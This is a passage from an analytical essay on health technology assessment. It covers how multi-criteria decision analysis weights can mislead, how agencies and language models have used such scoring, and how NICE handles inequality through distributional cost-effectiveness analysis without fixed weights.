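Now suppose the analyst learns that other treatments under review gain up to 2 QALYs per patient, and raises the top of the health scale from 1 QALY to 2. D's health score falls from 80 to 40 and E's from 40 to 20. With the same weights, D gets 30 points and E gets 35, so E now wins even though neither treatment has changed and nobody on the committee has changed their mind.

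With these weights, the difference between the mildest condition and the most severe was worth half a QALY per patient on the original scale, but is worth a whole QALY on the new one. The analyst has doubled the value of severity, and of equity, without consulting anyone. To preserve the committee's judgement, the analyst would have to raise the weight on health gain to about 67% and lower the other two to about 17% each. D would then win again, by about 33 points to 30.

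Swing weighting takes the range of each scale into account when setting weights. Committee members imagine a treatment at the bottom of every scale and decide which criterion they would most like to move to the top. That move, or swing, gets 100 points, and they rate the other swings against it. If a swing from 0 to 1 QALY gets 100 points, and the swings in severity and equity get 50 each, dividing by the total of 200 gives weights of 50%, 25% and 25%. If the health scale ran to 2 QALYs instead, members would be rating a larger health gain and might choose different weights.

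Many researchers ask people only how important each criterion is. *The use of MCDA in HTA* (Marsh, Sculpher and colleagues, 2018) cites a review in which half of the studies that reported their weighting method had ignored the range of the treatments' effects. The paper also closely examines a German assessment of a heart sensor. The weights in that assessment implied that people would prefer a very safe treatment that relieves symptoms to a less safe one that cures the disease. People may have that preference, but they gave their weights before the researchers told them anything about the treatment, so they could not have known how serious the disease or the side effects were.

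Newer studies often have the same weakness. *Multicriteria decision analysis in the Italian healthcare context* (Mercati, Vassallo and Donnaloja, 2026) reviewed 19 Italian studies. Nine used direct rating, in which people just assign numbers, and only one used swing weighting. In *Value contribution of trifluridine/tipiracil with bevacizumab*, a Catalan study of a drug combination for advanced bowel cancer, experts divided 100 points among the criteria by "relevance". They also rated each criterion from 1 to 5 as a check, but agreement between the two exercises would prove little, because neither required them to judge how much of one benefit was worth giving up for another.

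### A winner that improves nobody's health

Careful weighting is not enough if the criteria cannot sensibly be added. Suppose treatment F is for a devastating condition found only in deprived areas, but does not work, while treatment G brings a solid benefit to people with a milder condition. Adding up the points could rank F above G because F would score highly on severity and deprivation.

| | Health gain (50%) | Severity (25%) | Equity (25%) | Total |
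|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| G | 60 | 20 | 30 | 42.5 |

F wins by 7.5 points. G would overtake F if health gain had a weight above about 56%. If G scored 20 for health instead of 60, that weight would have to be above 79%. As long as severity and equity add points separately from health gain, a useless treatment can outscore a useful one.

Adding up points assumes preferential independence, meaning that how much people care about one criterion does not depend on the scores for the others. This assumption fails in health care, where the severity of a patient's illness adds to a treatment's value only if the treatment helps them. Morton (2017), in *Treacle and smallpox*, proposes two tests for this fault. A model fails the treacle test if a completely ineffective treatment can score higher than one that does some good. (Venice treacle was a popular remedy for plague in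 the 17th century.) It fails the smallpox test if a treatment for a disease that nobody has can score higher than one for a disease that people do have.

Morton applied the idea to a published model from an English primary care trust, a local NHS body that bought services. The top option had 7.87 points and the bottom one had 3.05. Morton set the top option's scores for need and effectiveness to zero, making it a useless treatment for a non-existent disease, and it still had 5.04 points. In the heart sensor study, Marsh and colleagues calculated that a placebo could score up to 0.914 out of 1, because improvement in efficacy had a weight of only 0.086. A placebo would probably score lower than that, since it would also do badly on some of the other criteria.

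Morton argues that a rule that fails when the answer is obvious shouldn't be trusted when the answer is hard to see, even if an agency would never score a useless treatment. Screening out such treatments wouldn't solve the problem anyway, because F would pass the screen and score 50.5 if it gained just 0.01 QALYs per patient.

A good swing-weighting interview should reveal the fault. Members first imagine a treatment at the bottom of every scale, which here means one with no health gain, and then consider whether it would be any better if its patients were sicker. Morton writes that he could not say how much severity matters without knowing how well the treatment works and how many people it could help.

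One remedy is to redefine the criteria. If the equity scale measured how much a treatment narrows the health gap between rich and poor areas, F would score 0 because it has no effect. Morton suggests replacing the separate criteria for effectiveness and severity with one that measures how close a treatment brings patients to a reference level of health.

The other remedy is to multiply. Thailand has used a multiplicative index to select essential medicines, and NICE's severity modifier also multiplies, so a treatment that gains no QALYs gets nothing however ill its patients are. A hypothetical version for all three criteria might be:

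Value = health score × (1 + 0.5 × severity score ÷ 100 + 0.5 × equity score ÷ 100)

F now scores 0 and G scores 75. D beats E by 96 to 60, and still wins by 48 to 30 if the health scale runs to 2 QALYs. The formula therefore solves two problems, provided that 0 on the health scale means no benefit. Somebody still has to choose the two figures of 0.5, which mean nothing without the severity and equity scales.

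### Counting the same benefit twice

The longer the list of criteria, the more likely they are to overlap. Suppose an agency scores both "QALYs gained" and "improvement in quality of life". Better quality of life already raises QALYs, so a drug that relieves pain earns points for the same relief under both headings. The weights could in theory allow for this, but people would find it hard to work out how much quality of life matters beyond its effect on QALYs.

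In *Does MCDA Trump CEA?*, Campillo-Artero, Puig-Junoy and Culyer (2018) find overlaps of this kind in EVIDEM, a widely used set of ready-made criteria on which the heart sensor study was based. Its criteria include a treatment's outcomes, the type of benefit it brings and what is known about it, and these are hard to tell apart. Campillo-Artero and colleagues also object to models that count both cost and cost-effectiveness, since cost is already part of cost-effectiveness. Agencies can fix much of this by dropping or merging criteria. Where some overlap is unavoidable, Marsh and colleagues suggest running the model once with each of the overlapping criteria to see whether the answer changes.

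### The health that other patients lose

Opportunity cost is much harder to fix. A report for NICE's Decision Support Unit, by Thokala (2011), in *Multiple Criteria Decision Analysis for Health Technology Assessment*, contains an example that makes the problem easy to see, although the report takes no side on whether NICE should adopt MCDA. It compares two hypothetical drugs, one more innovative and the other more cost-effective:

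| | Weight | More innovative drug | More cost-effective drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 8 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Equity | 1 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Innovation | 3 | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| Patient compliance | 2 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Quality of evidence | 3 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Weighted total | | 12.95 | 12.73 |

The innovative drug wins narrowly, but at £20,000 per QALY its net benefit is £15,850, against £25,600 for its rival. The difference of £9,750 is worth nearly half a QALY, yet the scoring reduces it to 0.72 against 0.84. Innovation supplies most of the points that outweigh it. The ranking would reverse if cost-effectiveness had a weight of 10 instead of 8, and a committee member would need an unusually clear idea of how the NHS spends its money to know which weight was right.

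In *Multicriteria Decision Analysis to Support Health Technology Assessment Agencies*, Baltussen, Marsh and colleagues (2019) found that 29 of the 36 studies they reviewed included cost as a criterion. They consider it unrealistic to expect people to weight cost properly, because few know the budget or what else the money could buy. Marsh and colleagues add that preferences are the wrong basis for this part of the decision. How much health the NHS gives up when it spends £1 million is a question of fact, even if the available estimates are poor.

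They propose leaving cost out of the score, using MCDA to build a broader measure of benefit than the QALY, and dividing the extra cost by it. An agency could then fund the treatments with the lowest cost per point until the money ran out. But most agencies assess one treatment at a time, so they would need a threshold for the cost of a point. To estimate it, they would have to know how many points the health service loses when it cuts something else. Campillo-Artero and colleagues argue that consistency requires scoring the services that are cut on every criterion too. Estimating the lost severity, equity and innovation points would be far harder than estimating the lost QALYs, and without those estimates the model favours new treatments in the same way the severity modifier does.

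Thokala also describes two methods that don't add up points. Outranking compares treatments criterion by criterion and can veto one that falls too far behind on an important criterion. With a slightly different set of weights, it favours the more cost-effective drug. Goal programming first applies a minimum standard on the most important criterion, then compares treatments on the others. In the example, the innovative drug meets the standard for cost-effectiveness only if its price falls from £9.15 to £5.00, after which it wins on equity and compliance. This method takes opportunity cost into account and resembles a company negotiating a discount.

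### The case for explicit weights

Defenders of MCDA accept many of these criticisms but blame poor practice rather than the method. Baltussen and colleagues, a group of 23 specialists, point out that a committee without weights has to keep many considerations in mind at once. Confident members can dominate the discussion. The same consideration may count for a lot in one meeting and very little in the next, and an outsider cannot tell that this has happened. If an agency fixes its weights in advance, publishes them and uses them every time, people can at least check whether it has treated similar cases alike.

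Some evidence suggests that this is a real problem at NICE. Holmes (2026), in *Can MCDA Informed AI Improve Consistency in HTA Decisions*, used MCDA software to imitate a NICE committee, with weights for clinical effectiveness, uncertainty, sustainability, equity and health need alongside data on cost-effectiveness. The software's recommendations generally matched NICE's, but where they differed, the public documents didn't explain why. Holmes concludes that transparent weights would help. But changing the weights made little difference to how often the two agreed, which could also mean that cost-effectiveness determined most of the recommendations. The conference abstract gives no agreement rate, so it's hard to tell how many disagreements there were to explain.

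Campillo-Artero and colleagues reply that an agency can be open about its values without combining them into a single score. Committees already do this when they discuss fairness alongside an incremental cost-effectiveness ratio. Campillo-Artero and colleagues also suspect that much of the precision in weighted scores is spurious and hides useful information, though they call this a conjecture that someone should test.

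I find the argument for consistency stronger than the argument for transparency. Published weights make it harder to treat similar cases differently. A 25% weight for severity looks clear to almost everyone, but D and E show that how much severity counts relative to another criterion can double when an analyst changes that criterion's scale.

### Scores, discussion and decision rules

An agency doesn't have to choose between a weighted total and an unstructured discussion. Baltussen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of MCDA, all of which begin with a table showing how each option performs on each criterion:

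| Kind | How the committee uses the table | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualitative | Discusses it and reaches a judgement | Room for considerations specific to the case | Importance of a criterion can drift between meetings |
| Quantitative | Scores, weights and adds, then discusses the ranking | Same weights each time | Usually misses opportunity cost |
| With decision rules | Applies a few simple rules, then discusses what they leave out | Can include opportunity cost | Remaining criteria still depend on discussion |

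NICE and the Dutch agency Zorginstituut Nederland use decision rules, although they don't call this MCDA. The Dutch agency applies its severity-based ceilings and then discusses whether anything else should change the answer. NICE's severity modifier works similarly. Both approaches quantify only how cost-effectiveness relates to a few other considerations, which makes those considerations easier to define properly. But nobody has thoroughly tested whether such rules lead to better decisions.

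Baltussen and colleagues advise agencies to include discussion whatever method they use. Of the 35 quantitative studies in their review, only 10 reported any discussion, and it changed the ranking in three. Perhaps the participants agreed with the scores, or found them hard to challenge because they were numerical. Marsh and colleagues doubt that discussion can make up for a formula whose assumptions are wrong. I think they are right about cases like F, because the total will mislead the committee unless members notice the fault, and then they will ignore the total.

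### What agencies have done with MCDA

NICE considered weights for its other criteria and decided against them. According to Baltussen and colleagues, most participants at an expert meeting NICE held in 2012 wanted the committee to keep making decisions by deliberation once it had settled on a plausible ICER, and the great majority advised against weighting the additional criteria. Participants at a Dutch meeting in 2015 reached a similar conclusion.

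Agencies elsewhere have gone further. *Incorporating MCDA into HTA* (Marsh, Thokala and colleagues, 2018) lists Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG), the Italian region of Lombardy, and Hungary among those using or exploring MCDA. Their methods differ. IQWiG's relies on surveys in which large numbers of patients choose between hypothetical treatments, so that analysts can work out how much each outcome matters to them. The surveys help to measure a treatment's benefit, but they don't establish how much priority one group of patients should have over another.

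Thailand began using MCDA in 2009 to help decide what universal health coverage should include, and was still using it nine years later. Seven groups, including patients, doctors and industry, nominate services. Researchers score the nominations, and panels decide which ones deserve a full assessment. In 2009, researchers presented assessments of nine of the 17 candidates, and the responsible committee recommended three for possible adoption. The scores therefore informed the choice of what to study, and people decided what to fund after seeing the evidence. It isn't even clear that the Thai process is quantitative. *Incorporating MCDA into HTA* describes weights supplied by policymakers, but Baltussen and colleagues class the process as qualitative. Sitaporn Youngkong, who led the original Thai study, is an author of both papers.

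Colombia relied much more heavily on the scores. Between 2011 and 2013 it had 314 technologies waiting for a decision and very little capacity to assess them. The health ministry selected 105, which officials, citizens and doctors scored on five-point scales. The weights came from a survey of 200 members of the public. The ministry then added the highest-ranked technologies to the benefits package until the budget ran out, after 70. Considering many technologies together under a fixed budget avoids the need for a threshold, at least for money that is not already committed to existing care. But the model included both severity and effectiveness, so it may have had the same fault that lets F rank above G.

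In Indonesia and Ghana, the results were advisory. A panel of 23 people in West Java agreed on weights for 50 possible HIV measures. The governor approved a five-year strategy that included the results, but it's uncertain how far the strategy determined spending. In Ghana, 63 policymakers took part in a choice survey to rank 26 health programmes, and the only evidence that the ministry used the ranking is anecdotal.

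Interest has continued since then. *Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Framework For Health Technology Prioritization In Mexico* (Gallegos-Rivero, Ortíz-Montaño and Pineda-López, 2025) describes a preliminary framework based on EVIDEM. *Developing the Iranian health insurance benefit optimization model* combines 13 criteria with decision rules. In Italy, Zorzetto (2026) tested a hospital framework that considers a technology's value separately from its effect on the budget. The study advised against routine use of the technology in its case study and concluded that an affordable technology may still not be worth having. Mercati and colleagues, who work for the consultancy IQVIA, conclude that the use of MCDA in Italy is growing, but 13 of the 19 studies they reviewed appeared between 2017 and 2020, and only three have appeared since.

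### When a language model supplies the numbers

Scoring hundreds of options takes a long time, so it is an obvious job for a language model. To set research priorities for Every Cure, a charity that looks for new uses for existing drugs, Sharp, Fragola and colleagues (2026), in *Quantify unmet medical need across the disease landscape*, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to score 22,701 diseases from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria. The scoring took about an hour and cost about $120. The model ranked a sample of 40 diseases in much the same order as medical experts did, with correlations of 0.845 for mortality and 0.822 for QALYs lost. The researchers had used 30 of the 40 to refine their prompt, so the model's performance on other diseases is less certain.

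People chose the weights, so the charity remained responsible for the value judgement. But they chose them by importance rather than by swings, and the index simply adds up the model's weighted scores. Mortality has a weight of 1 and QALYs lost 0.75. The researchers use QALYs lost to represent ill health, but the measure normally includes years lost to early death, so the index may count the same deaths twice. Totals can vary by 23 points, and how common a disease is accounts for only 1 of them. An index like this could easily fail the smallpox test. That may do little harm when a charity deliberately favours rare and deadly diseases, but a health service would need to rebuild the index before using it to decide what to fund.

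Other systems let the model choose the weights as well. Many use the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which compares criteria two at a time on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important) and converts the ratings into weights. *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models* (Han, Benamara and Zaraté, 2026) had models invent the criteria, compare them and calculate a total for 60 legal questions. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 73.3% without AHP to 81.7% with the best version of AHP, a gain of five questions. With a single set of AHP instructions, Llama 3's accuracy fell from 68.3% to 53.3%.

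Sensible criteria did not guarantee a good answer. When GPT-4o-mini worked through AHP in separate stages, its criteria were the closest match to those of human annotators in 40 of 75 cases, but only 61% of its decisions agreed with theirs. When it followed one set of instructions, its criteria were the closest match in 13 cases, but 80% of its decisions agreed.

Researchers often check whether a model's comparisons are consistent. If severity is three times as important as equity, and equity is three times as important as health gain, then severity should be nine times as important as health gain. *CritLens* (2026) reports that only 57.3% of the sets of comparisons its language model generated met the usual standard for consistency. In *Doc2AHP* (2026), several AI agents make the comparisons separately. Their average often fails this standard, so a "leader" agent gives guidance and an algorithm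 adjusts the weights. People have trouble with this too. Han and colleagues discarded 12 of the 20 sets of annotations by groups of law students because the criteria were invalid or the comparisons were inconsistent.

A consistency check can find contradictions between comparisons, but it cannot show whether the weights are reasonable or whether anyone holds the values they express. The comparisons in the last paragraph are perfectly consistent, and they give severity a weight of 69%, equity 23% and health gain 8%. With these weights, Treatment F, which does nothing, would score 92, and G would score 25.

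Training a model on expert judgements doesn't settle that either. In *One for All*, Wang, Zhang and Mu (2025) fine-tuned models, training them further on examples of the task, and raised their agreement with reference evaluations from about 60% to about 95%. But if the people who produced the reference evaluations ignored the scales or counted a benefit twice, a well-trained model will reproduce their mistakes.

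Most of the models in these studies are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones should make fewer errors in scoring and arithmetic. But the main objections to MCDA apply even if every score is right. In *Retrieval Augmented Decision-Making* (2025), for example, a language model scores each option from 1 to 9 on every criterion, and the system adds up the weighted scores. With a more capable model, high scores on other criteria could still make up for a lack of benefit. Multiplying the scores wouldn't solve this, because the lowest score is 1 and a useless treatment would never get zero.

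Letting a model invent criteria and weights for each case also gives up the best argument for weights, which is that an agency can fix them in advance and apply the same values to every decision. If a model weights severity at 25% for a cancer drug and 40% for a heart device, each report may look well reasoned, but patients with equally severe conditions will get different priority even though nobody decided they should.

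## Why does NICE show effects on inequality without weighting them?

NICE sets fixed weights for severity, which every committee applies, but it has refused to set any for inequality. Since May 2025, a company can submit an analysis of how its treatment would affect the health of richer and poorer groups, and the committee decides how much weight to give that effect. If the treatment would substantially narrow the health gap between these groups, the committee may accept a higher cost per QALY, but NICE does not specify how much higher.

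### Dividing gains and losses by deprivation

Distributional cost-effectiveness analysis (DCEA) shows how a technology's health gains and opportunity costs are distributed among social groups. NICE used to rely mainly on qualitative evidence about inequality, such as patients' accounts of poor access to care. In 2023 a company made a DCEA the main analysis in its submission, and NICE needed rules for judging it but had little guidance from other agencies to draw on. NICE's *Health inequalities modular update* (2025) cites a review of 46 agencies' manuals and names India's agency as the only one that recommends analysing effects on inequality, though that agency gives no details of how to do it.

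The method in NICE's *Support document* (2025) comes down to five steps:

1. Divide the population into fifths using the Index of Multiple Deprivation, which combines seven aspects of deprivation in small areas. An analyst can place patients in a group from their postcodes.
2. Estimate the QALYs that each group gains. This depends on how many people in the group have the condition, how many take the treatment and how well it works for them. Analysts should assume equal uptake unless they have good evidence against it.
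3. Estimate the QALYs that each group loses because the NHS spends the money here. The main analysis gives each group 20% of the loss. Two other scenarios put more of it on deprived groups. With a slight gradient, the shares run from 22% for the most deprived fifth to 18% for the least deprived, and with a moderate gradient from 24% to 16%.
4. Subtract the losses from the gains to get each group's net health benefit.
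5. Describe the inequality, for example by the gap between the most and least deprived groups.

A simple distributional cost-effectiveness analysis (DCEA) lets only the number of patients and their uptake of treatment differ between groups. A full DCEA can also let the treatment's effectiveness, quality of life and death rates from other causes differ. The simple version takes far fewer resources, but it would not show that a treatment works less well for poorer patients.

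The third step is the hardest to support with evidence. The few studies on this suggest that when the NHS displaces existing care, people in deprived areas lose more than their share. Some of the specialists NICE consulted thought these studies too flawed to rely on, so NICE assumed equal shares of the loss in the main analysis and required extra scenarios in which losses vary with deprivation.

### Who gains and who loses from treatment C

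Treatment C, the hypothetical treatment for a condition concentrated in deprived areas, gains 400 QALYs for its patients, while other patients lose 427 at a threshold of £30,000. Suppose 40% of the gains go to the most deprived fifth, and 25%, 15%, 12% and 8% go to the other fifths, from most to least deprived. Figures in the table are in QALYs, and some don't sum exactly because of rounding.

| Deprivation group | Gain | Loss, equal shares | Net, equal shares | Net, slight gradient | Net, moderate gradient |
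|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most deprived | 160 | 85 | +75 | +66 | +58 |
| Second | 100 | 85 | +15 | +10 | +6 |
| Third | 60 | 85 | −25 | −25 | −25 |
| Fourth | 48 | 85 | −37 | −33 | −29 |
| Least deprived | 32 | 85 | −53 | −45 | −36 |
| Whole population | 400 | 427 | −27 | −27 | −27 |
| Gap between most and least deprived | | | 128 | 111 | 94 |

With equal shares, the two most deprived groups gain 89 QALYs between them and the other three lose 116, which gives the total of −27. The gradient doesn't change that total, but with a moderate one the gap narrows by about a quarter less. If the studies of displaced care are right, NICE's main analysis makes expensive treatments look better for equality than they are.

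The gap can mislead when it is reported alone. If the displaced health is shared equally, every group loses the same amount, so the gap stays at 128 QALYs whatever the threshold. At £13,000 per QALY, the estimate of what the NHS actually pays for health, C would displace 985 QALYs. The most deprived fifth would lose 37 QALYs overall and the least deprived fifth 165. Every group would be worse off, yet inequality would still fall by 128 QALYs. NICE avoids this problem by asking for each group's gain, loss and net result. It also asks for the calculation at more than one threshold.

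It's also hard to say when a gap of this size matters. A fifth of England's population is roughly 11.5 million people, so 128 QALYs is about six minutes of full health per person. Some of the 21 current and former committee members at a NICE workshop doubted that the new rules would make any meaningful difference to inequality in England. NICE agrees that a single decision will rarely make such a difference, but argues that its decisions should be considered cumulatively. By that reasoning, a committee would do better to ask how much C narrows the gap per £1 million spent than how much it changes the national figures.

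### A higher threshold in place of a weight

Many published DCEAs take another step and weight each group's QALYs. Analysts can choose the weights directly or derive them from an inequality aversion parameter, a number expressing how much total health someone would give up for a more equal distribution of it. The Atkinson index is a common formula for this. It implies the following weight on a small health gain, compared with the same gain in the least deprived group:

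Weight = (lifetime QALYs in the least deprived group ÷ lifetime QALYs in this group)^parameter

Suppose people in the least deprived fifth can expect 70 QALYs over a lifetime, and those in the most deprived fifth can expect 60. A parameter of 0 gives QALYs in both groups a weight of 1. A parameter of 3.5 makes a QALY in the most deprived group worth about 1.7 in the least deprived, and a parameter of 11 makes it worth about 5.5.

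NICE doesn't allow either kind of weight. The committee sees the unweighted results and can apply "flexibility" to the ICER it is willing to accept, but only if robust evidence shows a substantial effect on inequality. It must also consider the health that other patients lose and explain its reasons. The adjustment should be smaller when the effect is less certain, although a committee can be more lenient if the evidence is poor because patients have faced barriers to care or to taking part in research.

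C costs £32,000 per QALY. If a committee would normally stop at £30,000 but accepts C because it reduces inequality, the result is the same as multiplying C's gains by 32 ÷ 30, or about 1.07. That raises 400 QALYs to 427, just enough to match the loss. A respondent quoted in NICE's *Health inequalities modular update consultation* (2025) objected that this flexibility is a form of implicit weighting. NICE replied that the flexibility is not analogous to a fixed weight, because each committee makes a complex judgement about a different set of circumstances. NICE is right that the weight is not fixed, but the flexibility still applies one, which varies from case to case.

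It is also less targeted than what a DCEA could supply. The 1.07 applies to all of C's patients, including those in the least deprived areas, who gain 32 QALYs, but not to the 85 QALYs that the most deprived fifth loses from other services. It does, however, treat everyone with the same condition alike. NICE also forbids committees from recommending a treatment only for particular social groups, so a rich patient with C's condition would have the same access as a poor one.

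### NICE's reasons and the objections to them

NICE considered an inequality modifier in 2020 and concluded that there might be a moral case for one but that the design needed more work. By 2025 it had several reasons for not using weights. Studies of public attitudes use different methods and produce widely varying estimates, and NICE was not satisfied that anyone had established a conceptual basis for using them in its decisions. It also feared that weights would embed one set of social preferences in the analysis and be hard to change if new evidence conflicted with them, which it thought likely. Finally, it argued that the value of reducing an inequality depends on which groups are involved, what caused the inequality, and how large and certain the effect is.

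The 26 organisations and individuals who responded to the consultation were divided. Some agreed that the estimates varied too much and that weights would be too prescriptive, while others thought the Atkinson index had a strong conceptual basis. Several asked how far a committee could move the threshold, and some were concerned that this part of its deliberations would not be transparent. NICE replied that setting objective conditions for a "substantial" effect was impractical, and left committees to judge both whether an effect was substantial and how much to adjust for it. Pharmaphorum's *NICE’s health inequalities modular update* called the resulting changes to the manual relatively minor.

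Some respondents suggested that NICE use provisional weights while researchers worked on better ones. NICE had done something similar with the quality-of-life scores from the newer EQ-5D questionnaire. NICE replied that it cannot calculate QALYs without some set of scores, whereas a DCEA is optional and works without weights. It also doubted that research would ever produce a definitive set of weights, and has not committed to paying for such research.

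How much the disagreement over parameters matters depends on the treatment. Suppose people in the five groups can expect 60, 63, 66, 68 and 70 lifetime QALYs, from most to least deprived. With equal shares of the loss, weighting changes C's total of −27 as follows:

| | Parameter 0 (no weighting) | Parameter 3.5 | Parameter 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C at £12,800 per patient | −27 | +23 | +301 |
| C at £14,400 per patient | −80 | −46 | +163 |

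At the lower price, a committee should fund C whether it accepts 3.5 or 11, so it wouldn't have to choose between them. At the higher price, the decision depends on which value it chooses. NICE is therefore right that uncertain weights can produce uncertain answers, but it could ask for results across a range of parameter values, as it does with thresholds and gradients. Leaving the parameter out doesn't help committees tell when the choice of value affects the decision and when it doesn't.

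Varied evidence also does not imply that the best weight is 1. NICE cites a review of 15 UK studies, of which 11 supported a more equal distribution of health, two opposed it and two were inconclusive. NICE accepts that the public would give up some total health to reduce inequality, and uses this to justify letting committees move the threshold at all.

### Treatments that widen the gap

NICE accepts that if reducing inequality makes a treatment more valuable, increasing inequality should make it less valuable. Committees can therefore lower the acceptable ICER as well as raise it. Some respondents considered this essential, arguing that an adjustment that only goes up would be biased and would cost the NHS more. Others warned that lowering the acceptable ICER would discourage innovation and keep medicines from patients.

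Rejecting a treatment because it widens inequality can also harm the most deprived group. Suppose Treatment A, which has no special connection to deprivation, gives its 500 QALYs equally to all five groups, and the 400 QALYs it displaces follow NICE's moderate gradient. The net gains are then 4, 12, 20, 28 and 36 QALYs, from most to least deprived. Every group is better off, but the gap between the most and least deprived widens by 32 QALYs. If a committee lowered its limit from £30,000 to £23,000 for this reason, it would reject A, and every group would lose its gain. Any treatment that adds costs and helps all groups equally will widen the gap if more deprived groups bear more of the loss, so this could be very common.

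NICE intends to lower the limit only in exceptional cases, where robust evidence shows a substantial increase in inequality. It has found little evidence about such technologies so far, though it mentions digital products that exclude people without the means to use them. The rule may seldom take effect in any case, because the company decides whether to submit a DCEA. Committee members at the workshop worried that companies would "game" the system by submitting only favourable results. The independent academic groups that review the evidence can criticise a company's DCEA only if the company submits it. These groups produce their own economic evaluations for NICE in appraisals of devices and in those that compare several medicines, but NICE's manual excludes DCEAs from that work. NICE is looking for a way to identify treatments that widen inequality without creating too much work, but until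 it finds one, its adjustments will mostly raise the limit.

### What committees have done with the evidence

Few appraisals have used a DCEA. *From Efficiency to Equity*, a review of 90 appraisals published between May 2024 and June 2025, found 20 that discussed equity and two that included a DCEA. Those two appraisals were of exagamglogene autotemcel (exa-cel), Vertex's gene-editing therapy, and began before the new rules.

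NICE appraised exa-cel for beta-thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder that in the UK mostly affects people of Pakistani, Indian and Bangladeshi origin. A stem cell transplant can cure it, but patients from minority ethnic backgrounds often struggle to find a matched donor. Exa-cel uses the patient's own cells, so it would give them a similar chance of a cure. Vertex, the manufacturer, submitted a distributional cost-effectiveness analysis (DCEA) and weighted its results with an inequality aversion parameter of 11. The academic reviewers preferred 3.5, from a more recent study. They also warned that exa-cel could increase inequality because it was so expensive and would displace so much other care. NICE's committee did not use the weights, but it considered the rest of the DCEA and accepted a higher incremental cost-effectiveness ratio (ICER) "than it otherwise would have done". It did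 not publish the ICER it accepted or the one it would otherwise have accepted.

In the sickle cell appraisal, the NICE committee would accept £30,000 to £35,000 per QALY, when the normal range was £20,000 to £30,000. It raised its limit partly because of inequality, but it also took into account weak evidence, the novelty of the treatment and the effect of the disease on carers, so how much inequality contributed is unknown. The reviewers questioned how the DCEA handled ethnicity and used deprivation data, but the committee did not discuss these concerns in detail. It relied on the whole body of evidence, including testimony about racial bias and about staff who had not believed patients' reports of pain.

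Even with the higher limits, exa-cel was too expensive for routine use under the committee's preferred assumptions in both appraisals. NICE recommended it for managed access, in which the NHS funds a treatment temporarily while researchers collect more data. The inequality adjustment helped, but the decision also depended on an optimistic scenario that gave more value to benefits far in the future.

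NICE's *Monitoring and implementation of the health inequalities modular update* (2026) found two more DCEAs by July 2026, both for cancer drugs and both done with the same online calculator. NICE had expected few, because the analysis takes a lot of data and the rules are for exceptional cases.

The first was for pembrolizumab, added to chemoradiotherapy for locally advanced cervical cancer. The DCEA covered cervical cancer at all stages and did not test how much the result depended on its assumptions. The company thought deprivation would play an even larger part in the advanced cases. One clinical expert feared that up to two years of hospital visits would be hardest for people with caring duties or inflexible jobs, while another saw each visit as a chance to keep them in care. NICE's committee accepted that the drug might reduce inequality, and took this into account when it set its limit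 at around the middle of the £25,000 to £35,000 range. High uncertainty about survival was a reason for a lower limit. The guidance is compatible with an implied inequality weight of 1.2, if uncertainty alone would have put the limit at £25,000, or of about 1.03, if it would have put the limit at £29,000.

The second was for zanidatamab, a treatment for advanced cancer of the bile ducts or gallbladder. The committee did not consider the differences between deprivation groups substantial. It also noted that few patients were eligible, and concluded that the drug's effect on inequality in the population would be negligible. The first reason is sound if the data are right. The second is weaker, because a drug for fewer patients also costs the NHS less in total. If C had 100 patients instead of 1,000, it would narrow the gap by a tenth as much and displace a tenth as much care, so the case for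 paying £32,000 per QALY would be the same. The severity modifier likewise does not depend on the number of patients.

### Why severity has a number and inequality does not

NICE's complaint about the evidence for inequality weights applies at least as strongly to its severity weights, which it took from its old end-of-life rule because there was almost no research on public preferences. For inequality, seven of the 15 studies in the UK review had estimated weights. NICE found the results too varied to use, but they were a better starting point than it had for severity.

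The argument that committees can manage without weights applies to severity as well as inequality, so it doesn't explain why NICE weights only severity of the two. A committee could look at how much health patients lose to a condition and decide through discussion how much that should matter. NICE asks for this with devices, because it has not yet extended the severity modifier to them.

NICE's point about context is more convincing. Shortfall measures severity on the same scale for every condition, but inequality has no such scale. The five deprivation groups capture much of the disadvantage in cervical cancer but less of it in sickle cell disease, where ethnicity and racial bias are central. A weight based on postcodes would therefore miss part of what the sickle cell committee wanted to correct. Unlike a severity weight, a weight for social groups also values the same recovery more highly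 in one patient than in another with the same illness, and the public may be less willing to accept that.

Cost probably matters too, although NICE does not list it among its reasons. For severity, NICE could keep the total extra weight at its existing level, but inequality has no existing total to match. Death rates are higher in more deprived groups for 31 of 34 common physical conditions, so a simple extra weight for treating diseases linked to deprivation could apply to most new medicines. That would raise spending and reduce care for other patients, many of whom are also poor.

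Severity and inequality can also overlap. EEPRU, a health economics research unit based at the universities of Sheffield and York, is studying whether committees might count the same disadvantage twice. Sickle cell disease qualified for both kinds of priority. Its absolute shortfall was 12.11 QALYs, just over the cut-off of 12, so exa-cel received a severity weight of 1.2. Together with the raised limit, this allowed £36,000 to £42,000 for each unweighted QALY. People can check the severity part of that figure but not the inequality part. The academic reviewers, for example, had disputed the shortfall, estimating it at 11.53.

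NICE's reasons therefore support its refusal to set one weight for every kind of inequality, but they don't justify a committee keeping the size of its own adjustment vague. The committee could publish both the ICER it accepted and the one it would have accepted if the treatment had no effect on inequality. That requires no survey, formula or fixed weight, and later committees could compare their own adjustments with this one.

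## Do people give the same weights when asked again or asked differently?

NICE decided against inequality weights partly because estimates of what the public wants vary widely. The estimates come from stated preference studies, surveys that infer what people value from their choices between hypothetical options. Bigger surveys will show more clearly how opinion divides if the estimates vary because people disagree. But if small changes to a questionnaire produce different answers, a bigger survey will only give a more precise estimate for one version of the questionnaire, and another version may give a different result.

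Answers can change for four reasons, and researchers test for each in a different way:

| What changes | How researchers test for it |
|---|---|
| Only the date | Ask the same people the same question again |
| The wording | Change a label or the order of the questions |
| The method | Replace a series of choices with, say, a slider or a rating |
| What people know | Ask before and after a video or a discussion |

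Individual answers can be unstable while the average stays the same. If ten people raise the weight they give to severity and ten others lower theirs by as much, the group's average doesn't move, even though all twenty changed their answers. A stable average may be good enough for a national policy, but an AI system that advises one committee member based on that member's own values needs that member's answers to be stable.

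### From seven choices to a weight

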